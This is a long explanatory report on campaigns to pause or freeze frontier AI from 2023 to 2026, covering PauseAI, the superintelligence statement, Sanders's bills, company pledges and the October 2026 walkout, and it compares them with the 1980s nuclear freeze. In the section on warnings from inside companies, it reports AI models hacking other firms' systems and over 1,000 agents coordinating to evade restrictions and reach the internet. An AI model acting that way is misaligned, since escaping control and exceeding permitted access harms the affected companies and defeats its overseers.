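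A critic in the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* argued that AI safety has no scientific consensus comparable to the one on climate change, so tactics copied from climate protesters are premature. PauseAI replies that 86% of AI researchers believe the control problem is real and important, and PauseAI US cites surveys that put the chance of extinction at one in six. That estimate is higher than the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A minority with much higher estimates pulled up the survey's average.

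Even if the chance of human extinction were 5% rather than one in six, it would justify a very expensive pause, provided that the pause made extinction much less likely. Whether it would is harder to judge. Belrose and Barnett disagree with PauseAI on this point because they expect a long pause to end in a sudden jump in capabilities.

Other critics accept the danger but would not pause yet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews treaty proposals including PauseAI's, recommends a conditional treaty. Countries would agree now to oversee large training runs, but pause only if auditors found the risk unacceptable. This is easier for governments to accept because they keep the benefits of AI in the meantime. However, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* concedes that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might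 lead to general AI within months. Auditors might then find the danger too late.

Da Rui and Fournes say another common belief, that a treaty is impossible because China would never agree, is self-fulfilling. They point out that in 2024 the Chinese Communist Party called for systems to oversee AI safety, and that China's 2025 safety framework listed loss of control as a risk. They also mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres, which suggests that the government wants to compete whatever it thinks of the risks. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when they wrote.

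### Jobs, copyright and other present harms

None of PauseAI's conditions for lifting the pause concerns jobs, wages or copyright. According to PauseAI's *Legal information*, the official purpose of its Dutch foundation is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI". PauseAI says its proposed ban on training with copyrighted material would help with copyright disputes and slow the growth of inequality, but it lists the ban among measures that "effectively slow down" AI development.

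Jobs became more prominent in 2026, when PauseAI's chapters began a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job". Da Rui and Fournes describe employment as an "accessible entry point" to a conversation about catastrophic risk. The French chapter collected more than seventy testimonies, held demonstrations in several cities at once and helped supporters send an estimated 1,000 emails to decision-makers. The campaign still called for a pause on frontier AI and had no separate demand for pay or retraining.

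PauseAI's supporters are less focused on extinction than its leaders are. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the appeal for funds, estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The Australian chapter tries to bring every conversation with politicians back to extinction. The critic who saw no scientific consensus thought the group was assembling opponents of AI who had little in common. Da Rui and Fournes share some of that worry. They list being taken for Luddites among the ways their movement could fail, and they want to keep the movement separate from general anti-AI sentiment.

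### The protests

Most of PauseAI's protests have coincided with a summit or targeted a company. In *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, the group billed its October 21, 2023 protest as the largest AI safety protest up to then, and it has described later ones similarly.

| Date | Place | Occasion or demand |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft's lobbying office, Brussels | First protest, by a handful of people |
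| October 21, 2023 | Seven places in six countries | Public concern about AI safety |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | First AI Safety Summit |
| February 2024 | OpenAI's headquarters, San Francisco | Protest against a leading lab |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | Summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Several countries, including Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Summit in France |
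| June 2025 | Google DeepMind's office, London | That the company keep its safety promises |
| February 23, 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | That the EU start negotiations on a pause treaty |
| February 28, 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Meta offices, London | That chief executives publicly support a pause |

The June 2025 protest was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released that March. At the Seoul summit a year earlier, Google had promised to be open about how it tests its models for severe risks and about any part governments and other outsiders play. It published its first safety report on the model only weeks after the release, and PauseAI accused it of breaking that promise. PauseAI's British chapter followed the protest with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, signed by 60 policymakers. *TIME*'s report on the letter established that Google DeepMind had not given the UK's AI Security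 Institute access to the model before releasing it.

A couple of months later, Google did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Da Rui and Fournes point to the timing, but it doesn't prove that the letter led Google to do so. Google could have met all the demands the protesters made that June without pausing any training.

In February 2026, the London marchers moved closer to the group's main goal by asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to back a pause publicly, as Hassabis had already done in principle. They saw this as a first step towards binding international rules. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers. The co-organisers included Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harms of existing AI products. Da Rui and Fournes report that, at the meeting afterwards, people who had come because of those harms also ended up supporting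 a pause.

Da Rui and Fournes treat protests mainly as a way to show politicians that voters care about the issue. A few hundred marchers can't force a government to negotiate a treaty. At a conference PauseAI held inside the European Parliament in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, told the two that she agreed with their position but needed more public support. Eight members attended. According to da Rui and Fournes, the conference led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, to suggest restricting AI development beyond certain levels of capability.

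### The demand in 2026 and the October walkout

PauseAI leaders Da Rui and Fournes write that they ultimately want a treaty with "a global moratorium on training the most capable systems". One forum overview of the campaign groups contradicts this, describing PauseAI as not specifically in favour of a moratorium. The confusion may arise because Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if somebody found one.

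The central demand therefore stayed the same in 2026, but PauseAI added the new veto over deployment and changed whom it addressed. After a surge of public interest in AI safety later in the year, Fournes urged supporters to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians. He wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and he wanted Britain to convene a summit for such a treaty.

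When Elmore appeared on PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson*, the host introduced her organisation's aim as "an international freeze". But Irreplaceable lists neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US among the 22 partners for the October 20 walkout, although it does list Stop the AI Race.

It is unclear whether PauseAI commented on the walkout or why it was not a partner. Its wish to stay apart from general anti-AI sentiment may have been one reason, but it had marched with Pull the Plug in February and endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March. It was also short of money. In June, da Rui and Fournes expected their funds to run out in October, but a donation then gave them about two more months.

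## October 2025 to September 2026: public consent, jobs and a pause bill

The 2023 open letter and PauseAI both made safety the main condition for ending a pause, and PauseAI also wanted democratic control over any superintelligence. Between October 2025 and September 2026, campaigners and legislators added conditions that neither earlier call had included. Some required the public to want superintelligence, and others made the end of a pause depend on what happened to workers.

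### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute behind the 2023 letter published a second, much shorter call on October 22, 2025. Apart from a paragraph of context, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until there is:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
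- "strong public buy-in"

The prohibition would stop much less than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, which covered every new model more powerful than GPT-4. Companies could keep training frontier models as long as none of them could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". But a company might not know that a model could do this until after training it. The statement gives no compute threshold or other test to apply beforehand, and it doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition.

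The 2025 statement added a new condition, requiring public buy-in before anyone builds a superintelligence. Even a company that had proved its system safe would have to wait until the public wanted it. PauseAI's condition of democratic control instead concerns who directs a superintelligence once it exists.

The new condition also meant that worries about jobs could prolong the ban. The institute lists concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to national security and extinction. Even if scientists one day agreed that a superintelligence would do exactly what its owners wanted, it could still take people's jobs, and voters could refuse their consent for that reason or any other.

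Stuart Russell, who signed both the 2023 letter and the statement, described the new demand as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This fairly describes the scientific condition but leaves out the public one. Yoshua Bengio, who also signed both, said the public needed a much stronger say.

It is hard to know what would count as "strong" buy-in, or which country's public would have to give it. The institute published a US poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 73% of Americans wanted robust regulation and only 5% supported unregulated development, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an announcement that the institute's website dates to the following March. Max Tegmark summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence",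 which counts everyone who didn't choose unregulated development as an opponent of the race.

In the same poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Some of them would presumably drop their objection if scientists did agree, so the two conditions are partly linked.

The statement now has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice as many as the 2023 letter. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that they included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Susan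 Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Most of those people signed as individuals. In March 2026, unions and religious organisations joined the safety groups in endorsing a common text. The Future of Life Institute announced it on March 4 as a statement of principles for keeping humans in charge of AI, shared by conservative, progressive and civil society groups.

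Three endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* represent workers: the American Federation of Teachers; SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and broadcasters; and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US federation of unions. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed it too. Endorsers concerned with catastrophic risk included PauseAI, ControlAI, Evitable and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and Progressive Democrats of America were also endorsers.

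Unions bring such a campaign long experience of lobbying and dues-paying members with jobs to lose, which a list of famous names can't provide. But an organisation can endorse principles without accepting every measure that other endorsers draw from them. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the declaration in the spring but declined in September to endorse a bill to ban superintelligence.

On September 15, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced an alliance of technology, research, investment and campaign groups. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke the same day at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

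### Sanders's halt to data-centre building

Sanders had already proposed a moratorium that would end only once demands about work and wealth were met. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. He introduced the bill, S. 4214, with support from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on March 25, according to the U.S. Senate.

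The moratorium would apply to any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and to any site with a maximum load above 20 megawatts that has the densely powered server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. Builders would have to stop work on sites already under construction.

Companies could continue training and selling models in their existing data centres. The bill would therefore slow AI development by limiting the growth of computing power, whereas a training pause would restrict training but let companies keep adding chips. The bill would also largely avoid the compute overhang that critics of the 2023 letter feared, because companies could keep using their chips but could not install more in new US data centres or upgrade those in existing ones. To keep companies from moving abroad, the bill would prohibit exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

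The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release and approves only those that are safe and effective, and that do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and a way of sharing the companies' wealth with the American people
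- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only with the consent of the communities around them

One of those laws would also have to declare the moratorium over. Seven months before the October walkout, then, a bill in Congress already made the end of a halt depend on regulation, public consent and shared benefits. The consent was local, however, so a town could refuse a data centre, but the public as a whole would have no vote on how companies used the ones they had.

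The condition on jobs is very demanding if read literally, because no law can guarantee that AI won't displace any workers. In practice, Congress would decide what was good enough when it voted to end the moratorium. A later Congress could also repeal the whole act without meeting any of the conditions, so they are best understood as the sponsors' terms for a deal.

The secretary of energy would enforce the bill and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms.

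The bill's findings repeat long passages from the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, but much of the case for the bill comes from executives' predictions about work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Jim Farley of Ford expected it to eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the United States within a decade. These forecasts are weak evidence of what will happen, particularly when they come from people who sell AI, but they make it awkward for the industry to call worries about job losses far-fetched.

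In the press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders called for "serious public debate and democratic oversight". Ocasio-Cortez talked about surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. Data centres also worry many people who have no strong views on superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) cited a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

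On June 18 Sanders proposed a bill for a sovereign wealth fund that would give the public half of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A one-time tax on the companies' stock would finance it. The fund would also give the government a reason to want those companies to grow, which could make a future Congress less willing to pause them.

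### What the companies promised, and the marches

While Sanders worked on legislation, protesters in San Francisco wanted a commitment from the companies. Several companies had made various promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders listed three of them in September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) listed others in its invitation to a march on March 21.

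| Company | What it had said | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | If its models outpaced its own safeguards |
| OpenAI | In 2025, that it would "halt further development" | If it could not operate its technology safely |
| Meta | In 2025, that it would "stop development" | If it could not operate its technology safely |
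| Google DeepMind | In January 2026, through its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that it was open to a pause | If other companies and countries also paused |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each promised to act if their own models became too dangerous, whatever their rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment. The usual argument against such promises is that a company that stops alone loses its lead to competitors, who may be less careful. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that year that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, a remark that Sanders quoted in the data-centre bill.

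OpenAI kept its written pledge to pause at a "critical" level of risk, but the company itself judges when the pledge applies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that several outside experts thought OpenAI might have reached that level. One of its unreleased models had been involved in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not confirm that it had reached the critical level. It said it had deactivated the model, which it described as a research prototype, and restricted access to it.

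Stop the AI Race wanted a conditional promise to pause if every other major lab did, which a company could make without risking its position. The demand did not concern jobs or public consent. In March, the group marched from Anthropic's offices to OpenAI's and then xAI's. At the march, the organiser Michael Trazzi told Campbell that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction. Campbell reported a crowd of "dozens", while the group's event page lists 189 people as having gone.

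Companies could keep such promises for years without ever pausing. Suppose that five companies each promise to stop training if the other four stop. If all five keep training, none has broken its promise, because the others never stopped. For a pause to happen, someone would still have to set a date for all five and check that they had complied.

The July wording came a little closer to dealing with this. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) recorded a demand that each company pause if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same", which at least implies some kind of verification. In a post before the march, Trazzi added China to the condition. That made the promise safer for American companies to make but less likely to take effect, since one Chinese developer could release them all from it by refusing to pause.

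Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups on July 11. Hundreds came, and they also marched to Google DeepMind, according to *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026). Trazzi passed on a prediction by the writer Scott Alexander that about half would come from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. A conditional training pause would do little for people whose main complaint was a data centre near their home.

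By then, executives had begun to speak more favorably about slowing down. Trazzi replied that a chief executive who "expects" to do something has not committed to doing it. That is a reasonable standard after Anthropic's decision in February to withdraw a public commitment it had made in 2023, although the withdrawal also shows that such commitments may be worth little.

### Warnings from inside the companies

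Several incidents that summer made losing control of AI seem less hypothetical. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one case, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that more than 1,000 AI agents at the company had found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around its restrictions.

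On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which many people described as a large step towards artificial general intelligence. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. This was a notable admission from a leading lab's head of research. His wording still allows labs to continue at maximum speed for a while, and then to slow down rather than stop.

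Amodei's essay came out about a week later. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, reported that Amodei had endorsed slowing the AI race, and Trazzi wrote that he and Sam Altman of OpenAI now both wanted the government to intervene in "pacing the frontier". A government rule would bind all American companies, so none would have to trust its rivals' promises. But "pacing" can mean anything from a long halt to a slightly later release date.

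Since Washington hadn't answered the executives, Stop the AI Race asked San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city. About two dozen people came to the rally on September 17, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The city could at most try to stop work in the companies' offices, because the data centres that train their models are mostly elsewhere.

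Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) attacked the executives on different grounds. The group, which campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare, described them as calling for a "pause". Its director, Evan Greer, said people should believe the executives about the danger but not let them write the rules. She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to pass strict regulation "without undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players".

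Greer's last point is her strongest. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and licence applications much more easily than small ones, so a rule that slows the whole industry may still help protect its leaders from competition. Critics of the 2023 letter had also objected to letting the industry set the terms, but they thought talk of extinction was mostly hype. Greer accepted that unregulated AI was an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", but she did not ask for a pause.

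### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that went much further than the executives had asked. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released the full text on September 23.

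The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill's "most" sets a much lower bar than the "essentially all" of the 2025 statement. Its definition is close to what OpenAI calls artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work), so the bill would permanently outlaw something very like the company's stated goal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, was stricter still, defining superintelligence to include systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily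 be modified to do so.

Casar also told reporters that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, relying on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. A ban on every system able to deceive people could affect products already on sale, because existing chatbots can write convincing lies.

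The temporary pause covers systems whose training uses 10²⁵ operations or more. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 10,000 chips would reach that amount in 29 days. Even GPT-4 probably exceeded it, so the pause would block the training of many models well behind the frontier. Casar stressed that the pause would not stop all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

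The pause would begin at once and last, with no fixed end date, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Federal departments nearly always have vacancies, so the pause could last years if officials read "fully staffed" literally. A president who disliked the pause would have a reason to fill the posts quickly and approve lenient rules, because the requirement for the rules, as Stan reports it, is only that they be clear.

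Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit plans before developing a new system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Greer worried that this kind of licensing could entrench the largest companies.

Neither Sanders's announcement nor the summary makes the end of the pause depend on jobs, shared wealth or a public vote. Sanders said that the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future", but under the bill the public would take part through Congress and the new department. His demands about workers and wealth remained in the data-centre bill and the sovereign wealth fund. The bill's ban on superintelligence has no exit condition, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it. Under the 2025 statement, scientific consensus and public buy-in would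 be enough to lift the prohibition.

Enforcement would be far tougher than in the data-centre bill. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government forces a company to dissolve. Sanders's office compared the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also presented the bill as a way to hold companies "to their words", and cited Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause without mentioning that Anthropic had withdrawn it.

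The bill would start the American pause without waiting for China or any other country to agree, though it also directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without such an agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, which is a good argument for regulation but does not answer the worry about China. Sanders came closer to answering it by recalling that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. He urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

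Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right that the first country to build it gains a decisive advantage, stopping alone would be reckless. Sanders's case depends instead on the assumption that nobody could control superintelligence, including the country that built it first.

Some employees of the leading labs sided with Sanders. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in support of the bill that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the sponsors that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited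 the two legislators with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

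## October 20, 2026: who called the walkout and what a freeze would stop

Less than four weeks after Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill, people in about 50 places walked out to demand "Freeze AI Now." This demand was much shorter than the bill and left out its compute threshold, new federal department and prison terms. The groups that adopted it wanted to stop several different things.

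### Irreplaceable and its partners

Irreplaceable is based in New York and launched in August 2026. In an advertisement for an Organizing Director before the launch, the group wrote that people worried about AI had spent years on "white papers and closed-door meetings" and had never built any political power. Applicants needed ten years of organising experience, a "populist orientation" and a record of meeting the turnout figures they promised. They did not need to know much about AI policy if they were willing to learn.

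The salary was $150,000 to $175,000 a year, at least a quarter of what PauseAI had spent in three years.

KQED reported that several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions had founded the group. The advertisement said only that the team "includes veterans of" those movements and of progressive election campaigns. The difference matters because a former union employee may bring only experience, without the members a union leader can bring along.

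The organisation has two legal arms. One is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donations to it are tax-deductible, but it can't support candidates. The other falls under section 501(c)(4), which lets it lobby without limit and take some part in elections.

Irreplaceable first listed 18 partners for the walkout and later 22. National Nurses United is the only trade union among them. The environmental groups include the Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch and the Campus Climate Network. Others organise young voters, women, immigrants or Asian Americans, and Public Citizen works for consumers. A small minority, including Evitable and Stop the AI Race, campaign on catastrophic risk.

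The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, had campaigned on AI before October. Common Dreams (2026) reported that more than 30 student activists gathered at OpenAI's new lobbying office near the White House on August 10, in a protest that involved the group. Police arrested several of them. One protester said that young people had no guarantee of a job after college or of clean drinking water. On the opposing side, Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, was expected to spend $200 million on the midterm elections.

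Conservative and religious organisations had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March, alongside unions and safety groups, but the walkout's partners came mostly from the left.

### The walkouts

KQED put the walkout at 50 cities and college campuses, including sites in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. That figure presumably came from the organisers, since no single newsroom could easily have checked it. An earlier list by Irreplaceable had 22 sites in 12 states and Washington, DC. Nineteen were campuses, and the other three were community walkouts in New Orleans; Portland, Maine; and Leesburg, Georgia. Every entry read "Details coming soon", so the list shows only what the organisers planned.

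Reporters saw small crowds. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. News 12 reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase and a second walkout at Fordham University in New York City. Organisers in Boston had told Boston 25 News to expect students from seven institutions, including MIT and Harvard, as well as professors and workers. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that "dozens" of people came to the steps of the State House (*Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally*, 2026).

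If all 50 places drew between 25 and 75 people, the national total was between 1,250 and 3,750. This is a guess based on a few sites, and it leaves out students who walked out of class and went home. A rally in a big city may well draw more people than one at a small college, but the total was almost certainly in the thousands at most. The walkout came two weeks before an election in which the protesters hoped to get politicians' attention.

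Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the San Francisco rally, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race also spoke. One sign there read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", similar to the complaint about "unelected tech leaders" in the 2023 open letter.

Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers' union, told the Boston crowd that "our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors". He wanted "schools, not screens", an objection to products that schools can already buy. The day before, *‘It’s a black box’* (Adame, 2026) had described the Boston walkout's aim as raising awareness of the risks to people's communities, lives and jobs. Organisers also expected speeches on democracy and the environment.

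At Fordham, first-year student Quincy Aust called AI a dangerous and unregulated tool. News 12 summarized the New York students' demand as stronger regulation. This is a much milder demand than a freeze, because a company could comply with stronger regulation and still train a new model every few months.

### What "freeze" could cover

News reports described the freeze in at least four ways. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that protesters in Boston wanted government to freeze "frontier" AI, which would leave small and specialised models alone. Boston 25 News wrote of a national freeze on AI development, without limiting it to frontier AI. KQED described a pause on the development of AI in one sentence and a freeze on *rapid* development in another, and the second might only mean slowing down. These descriptions leave unclear whether the freeze would cover training, products or data centres,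 which companies would have to obey, and who would check.

Irreplaceable's other statements suggest a focus on the most advanced systems. On a recruitment site, Irreplaceable says its mission includes preventing the development of "superintelligence that poses existential risks to humans and the planet". The walkout page also quotes Sanders, who called it irresponsible to let companies "make these products even more advanced". Both statements concern future models, so a freeze on training fits them best. But the same page includes a promise that supporters will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", and of these only the concern about lives is mainly about future models.

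| If "freeze" means a halt to | Companies could still | Complaint it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Sell existing models and build data centres | AI escaping human control |
| Releasing new AI products | Train new models and use them in-house | AI spreading through schools and workplaces |
| Building data centres | Train and sell models with the chips they have | Water, electricity and land |
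| All three | Sell the products already on the market | Most of them, but only in part |
| Rapid progress | Do all of these things more slowly | Too little time for lawmakers to react |

A freeze on training might make things worse for workers at first. Suppose that the owner of the 20,000 chips in the earlier example could no longer train anything, and used them all to run its finished model with 500 billion parameters. A model of that size needs about 10¹² operations to produce one token, so the chips could in principle produce:

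(2 × 10⁴ chips) × (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) ÷ 10¹² = 8 × 10⁶ tokens a second

Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real figure would be lower. Even a tenth of it would be enough to run thousands of AI agents at 100 tokens a second each. The owner would want to sell that capacity, probably at a lower price, and some of the buyers would use it for office work.

A freeze on releases would protect the office workers for longer, but a company could still lose control of a model it used only in-house, and outsiders might be slower to notice.

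Some partners already had their own ideas of what should stop. Food & Water Watch had called for a national moratorium on new data centres in 2025, and National Nurses United has long objected to hospitals using AI in place of nurses' judgment. Stop the AI Race wants the leading labs to stop training more capable models. All three can march for a "freeze", and the coalition would probably have lost some members if it had defined the word exactly. The groups will find it harder to avoid disagreeing once a member of Congress asks them which bill to support.

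The widest freeze would require both of Sanders's bills, one for data centres and one for training runs. Companies could still keep selling today's chatbots.

It is also unclear whom a "national" freeze would bind. If the law covered only computing on American soil, OpenAI or Google could train its next model in a data centre abroad. Congress could instead bind American companies wherever they operate, as it does with some sanctions, but officials would then need records from foreign data centres, whose host governments might not cooperate.

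### The nuclear freeze of the 1980s

Irreplaceable's model, the nuclear freeze campaign, had an equally short slogan but a much clearer demand, which specified what would stop and which governments would have to stop it. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. As Lovely recounts, it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

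Forsberg chose such a broad demand on purpose. She argued that most people stayed away from campaigns against single weapons because those campaigns involved technical arguments and asked their own country to act alone. She thought a freeze on everything, by both sides, was easier to understand and felt fairer, and she predicted "overwhelming popular support" for it.

She was right about the support. In 1980, Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other peace activists put a freeze proposal on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. Ronald Reagan carried the districts, and 59% of voters approved the proposal. The freeze won nearly all the later votes, which covered about a third of the American electorate. Retired admirals, unions and advocates of balanced budgets joined radical pacifists in supporting it. Henry Maar's history *Freeze!*, which Lovely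 cites, concludes that religious groups were the most important backers and calls the National Conference of Catholic Bishops the movement's "moral backbone".

None of the walkout's 22 partners is a religious body, although Irreplaceable plans to bring in faith leaders in 2027. The October 20 turnout is a weaker guide to the group's prospects than a comparison with Central Park might suggest, because Forsberg's campaign took about two years to get from a manifesto to a million marchers, and Irreplaceable had been public for only two months. But the nuclear campaigners started by winning local votes, which gave politicians some evidence of what people who didn't march thought, and a protest by two dozen people outside an office can't provide that.

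In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for a "mutual and verifiable" nuclear freeze. At the time, satellites could photograph missile silos and seismographs could pick up most underground tests, but it was much harder to know what went on inside a weapons factory. AI training is more like the factory because it happens indoors, on the same chips that companies use to serve customers.

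### What happened after the Central Park rally

Irreplaceable's account of 1982 is short. Experts called the freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The two governments did step back in the end, but the dates make it hard to give the rally the credit:

- April 1982: Reagan says in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".
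- June 1982: The rally takes place on June 12. Three days later the Soviet Union promises at the United Nations not to use nuclear weapons first. On June 29 the two countries open talks in Geneva on cutting long-range weapons.
- 1983: The House of Representatives passes a freeze resolution in May, and the Senate rejects one in October. In November new American missiles arrive in Western Europe, Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks on such missiles, and a NATO exercise alarms Soviet leaders.
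- November 1984: Reagan wins 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.
- December 1987: Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev sign a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

Five and a half years passed between the rally and the treaty, and the danger grew for the first year and a half. Neither government adopted the freeze, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986.

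Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns against the bomb, gives it a great deal of credit for pushing Reagan towards negotiation and influencing Gorbachev. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates the change in American policy to January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, and traces it largely to Reagan's own alarm at how easily a war might start. Other accounts stress Reagan's long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons, or the state of the Soviet economy.

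These explanations can all be partly true. Reagan gave his radio address a month after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, when the freeze was winning votes around the country, and the White House very likely noticed. Both the address and his offer of talks that May came before the Central Park rally. The campaign as a whole probably made arms control harder for the president to ignore. The rally was its most famous day, but there is little reason to think it changed either government's position.

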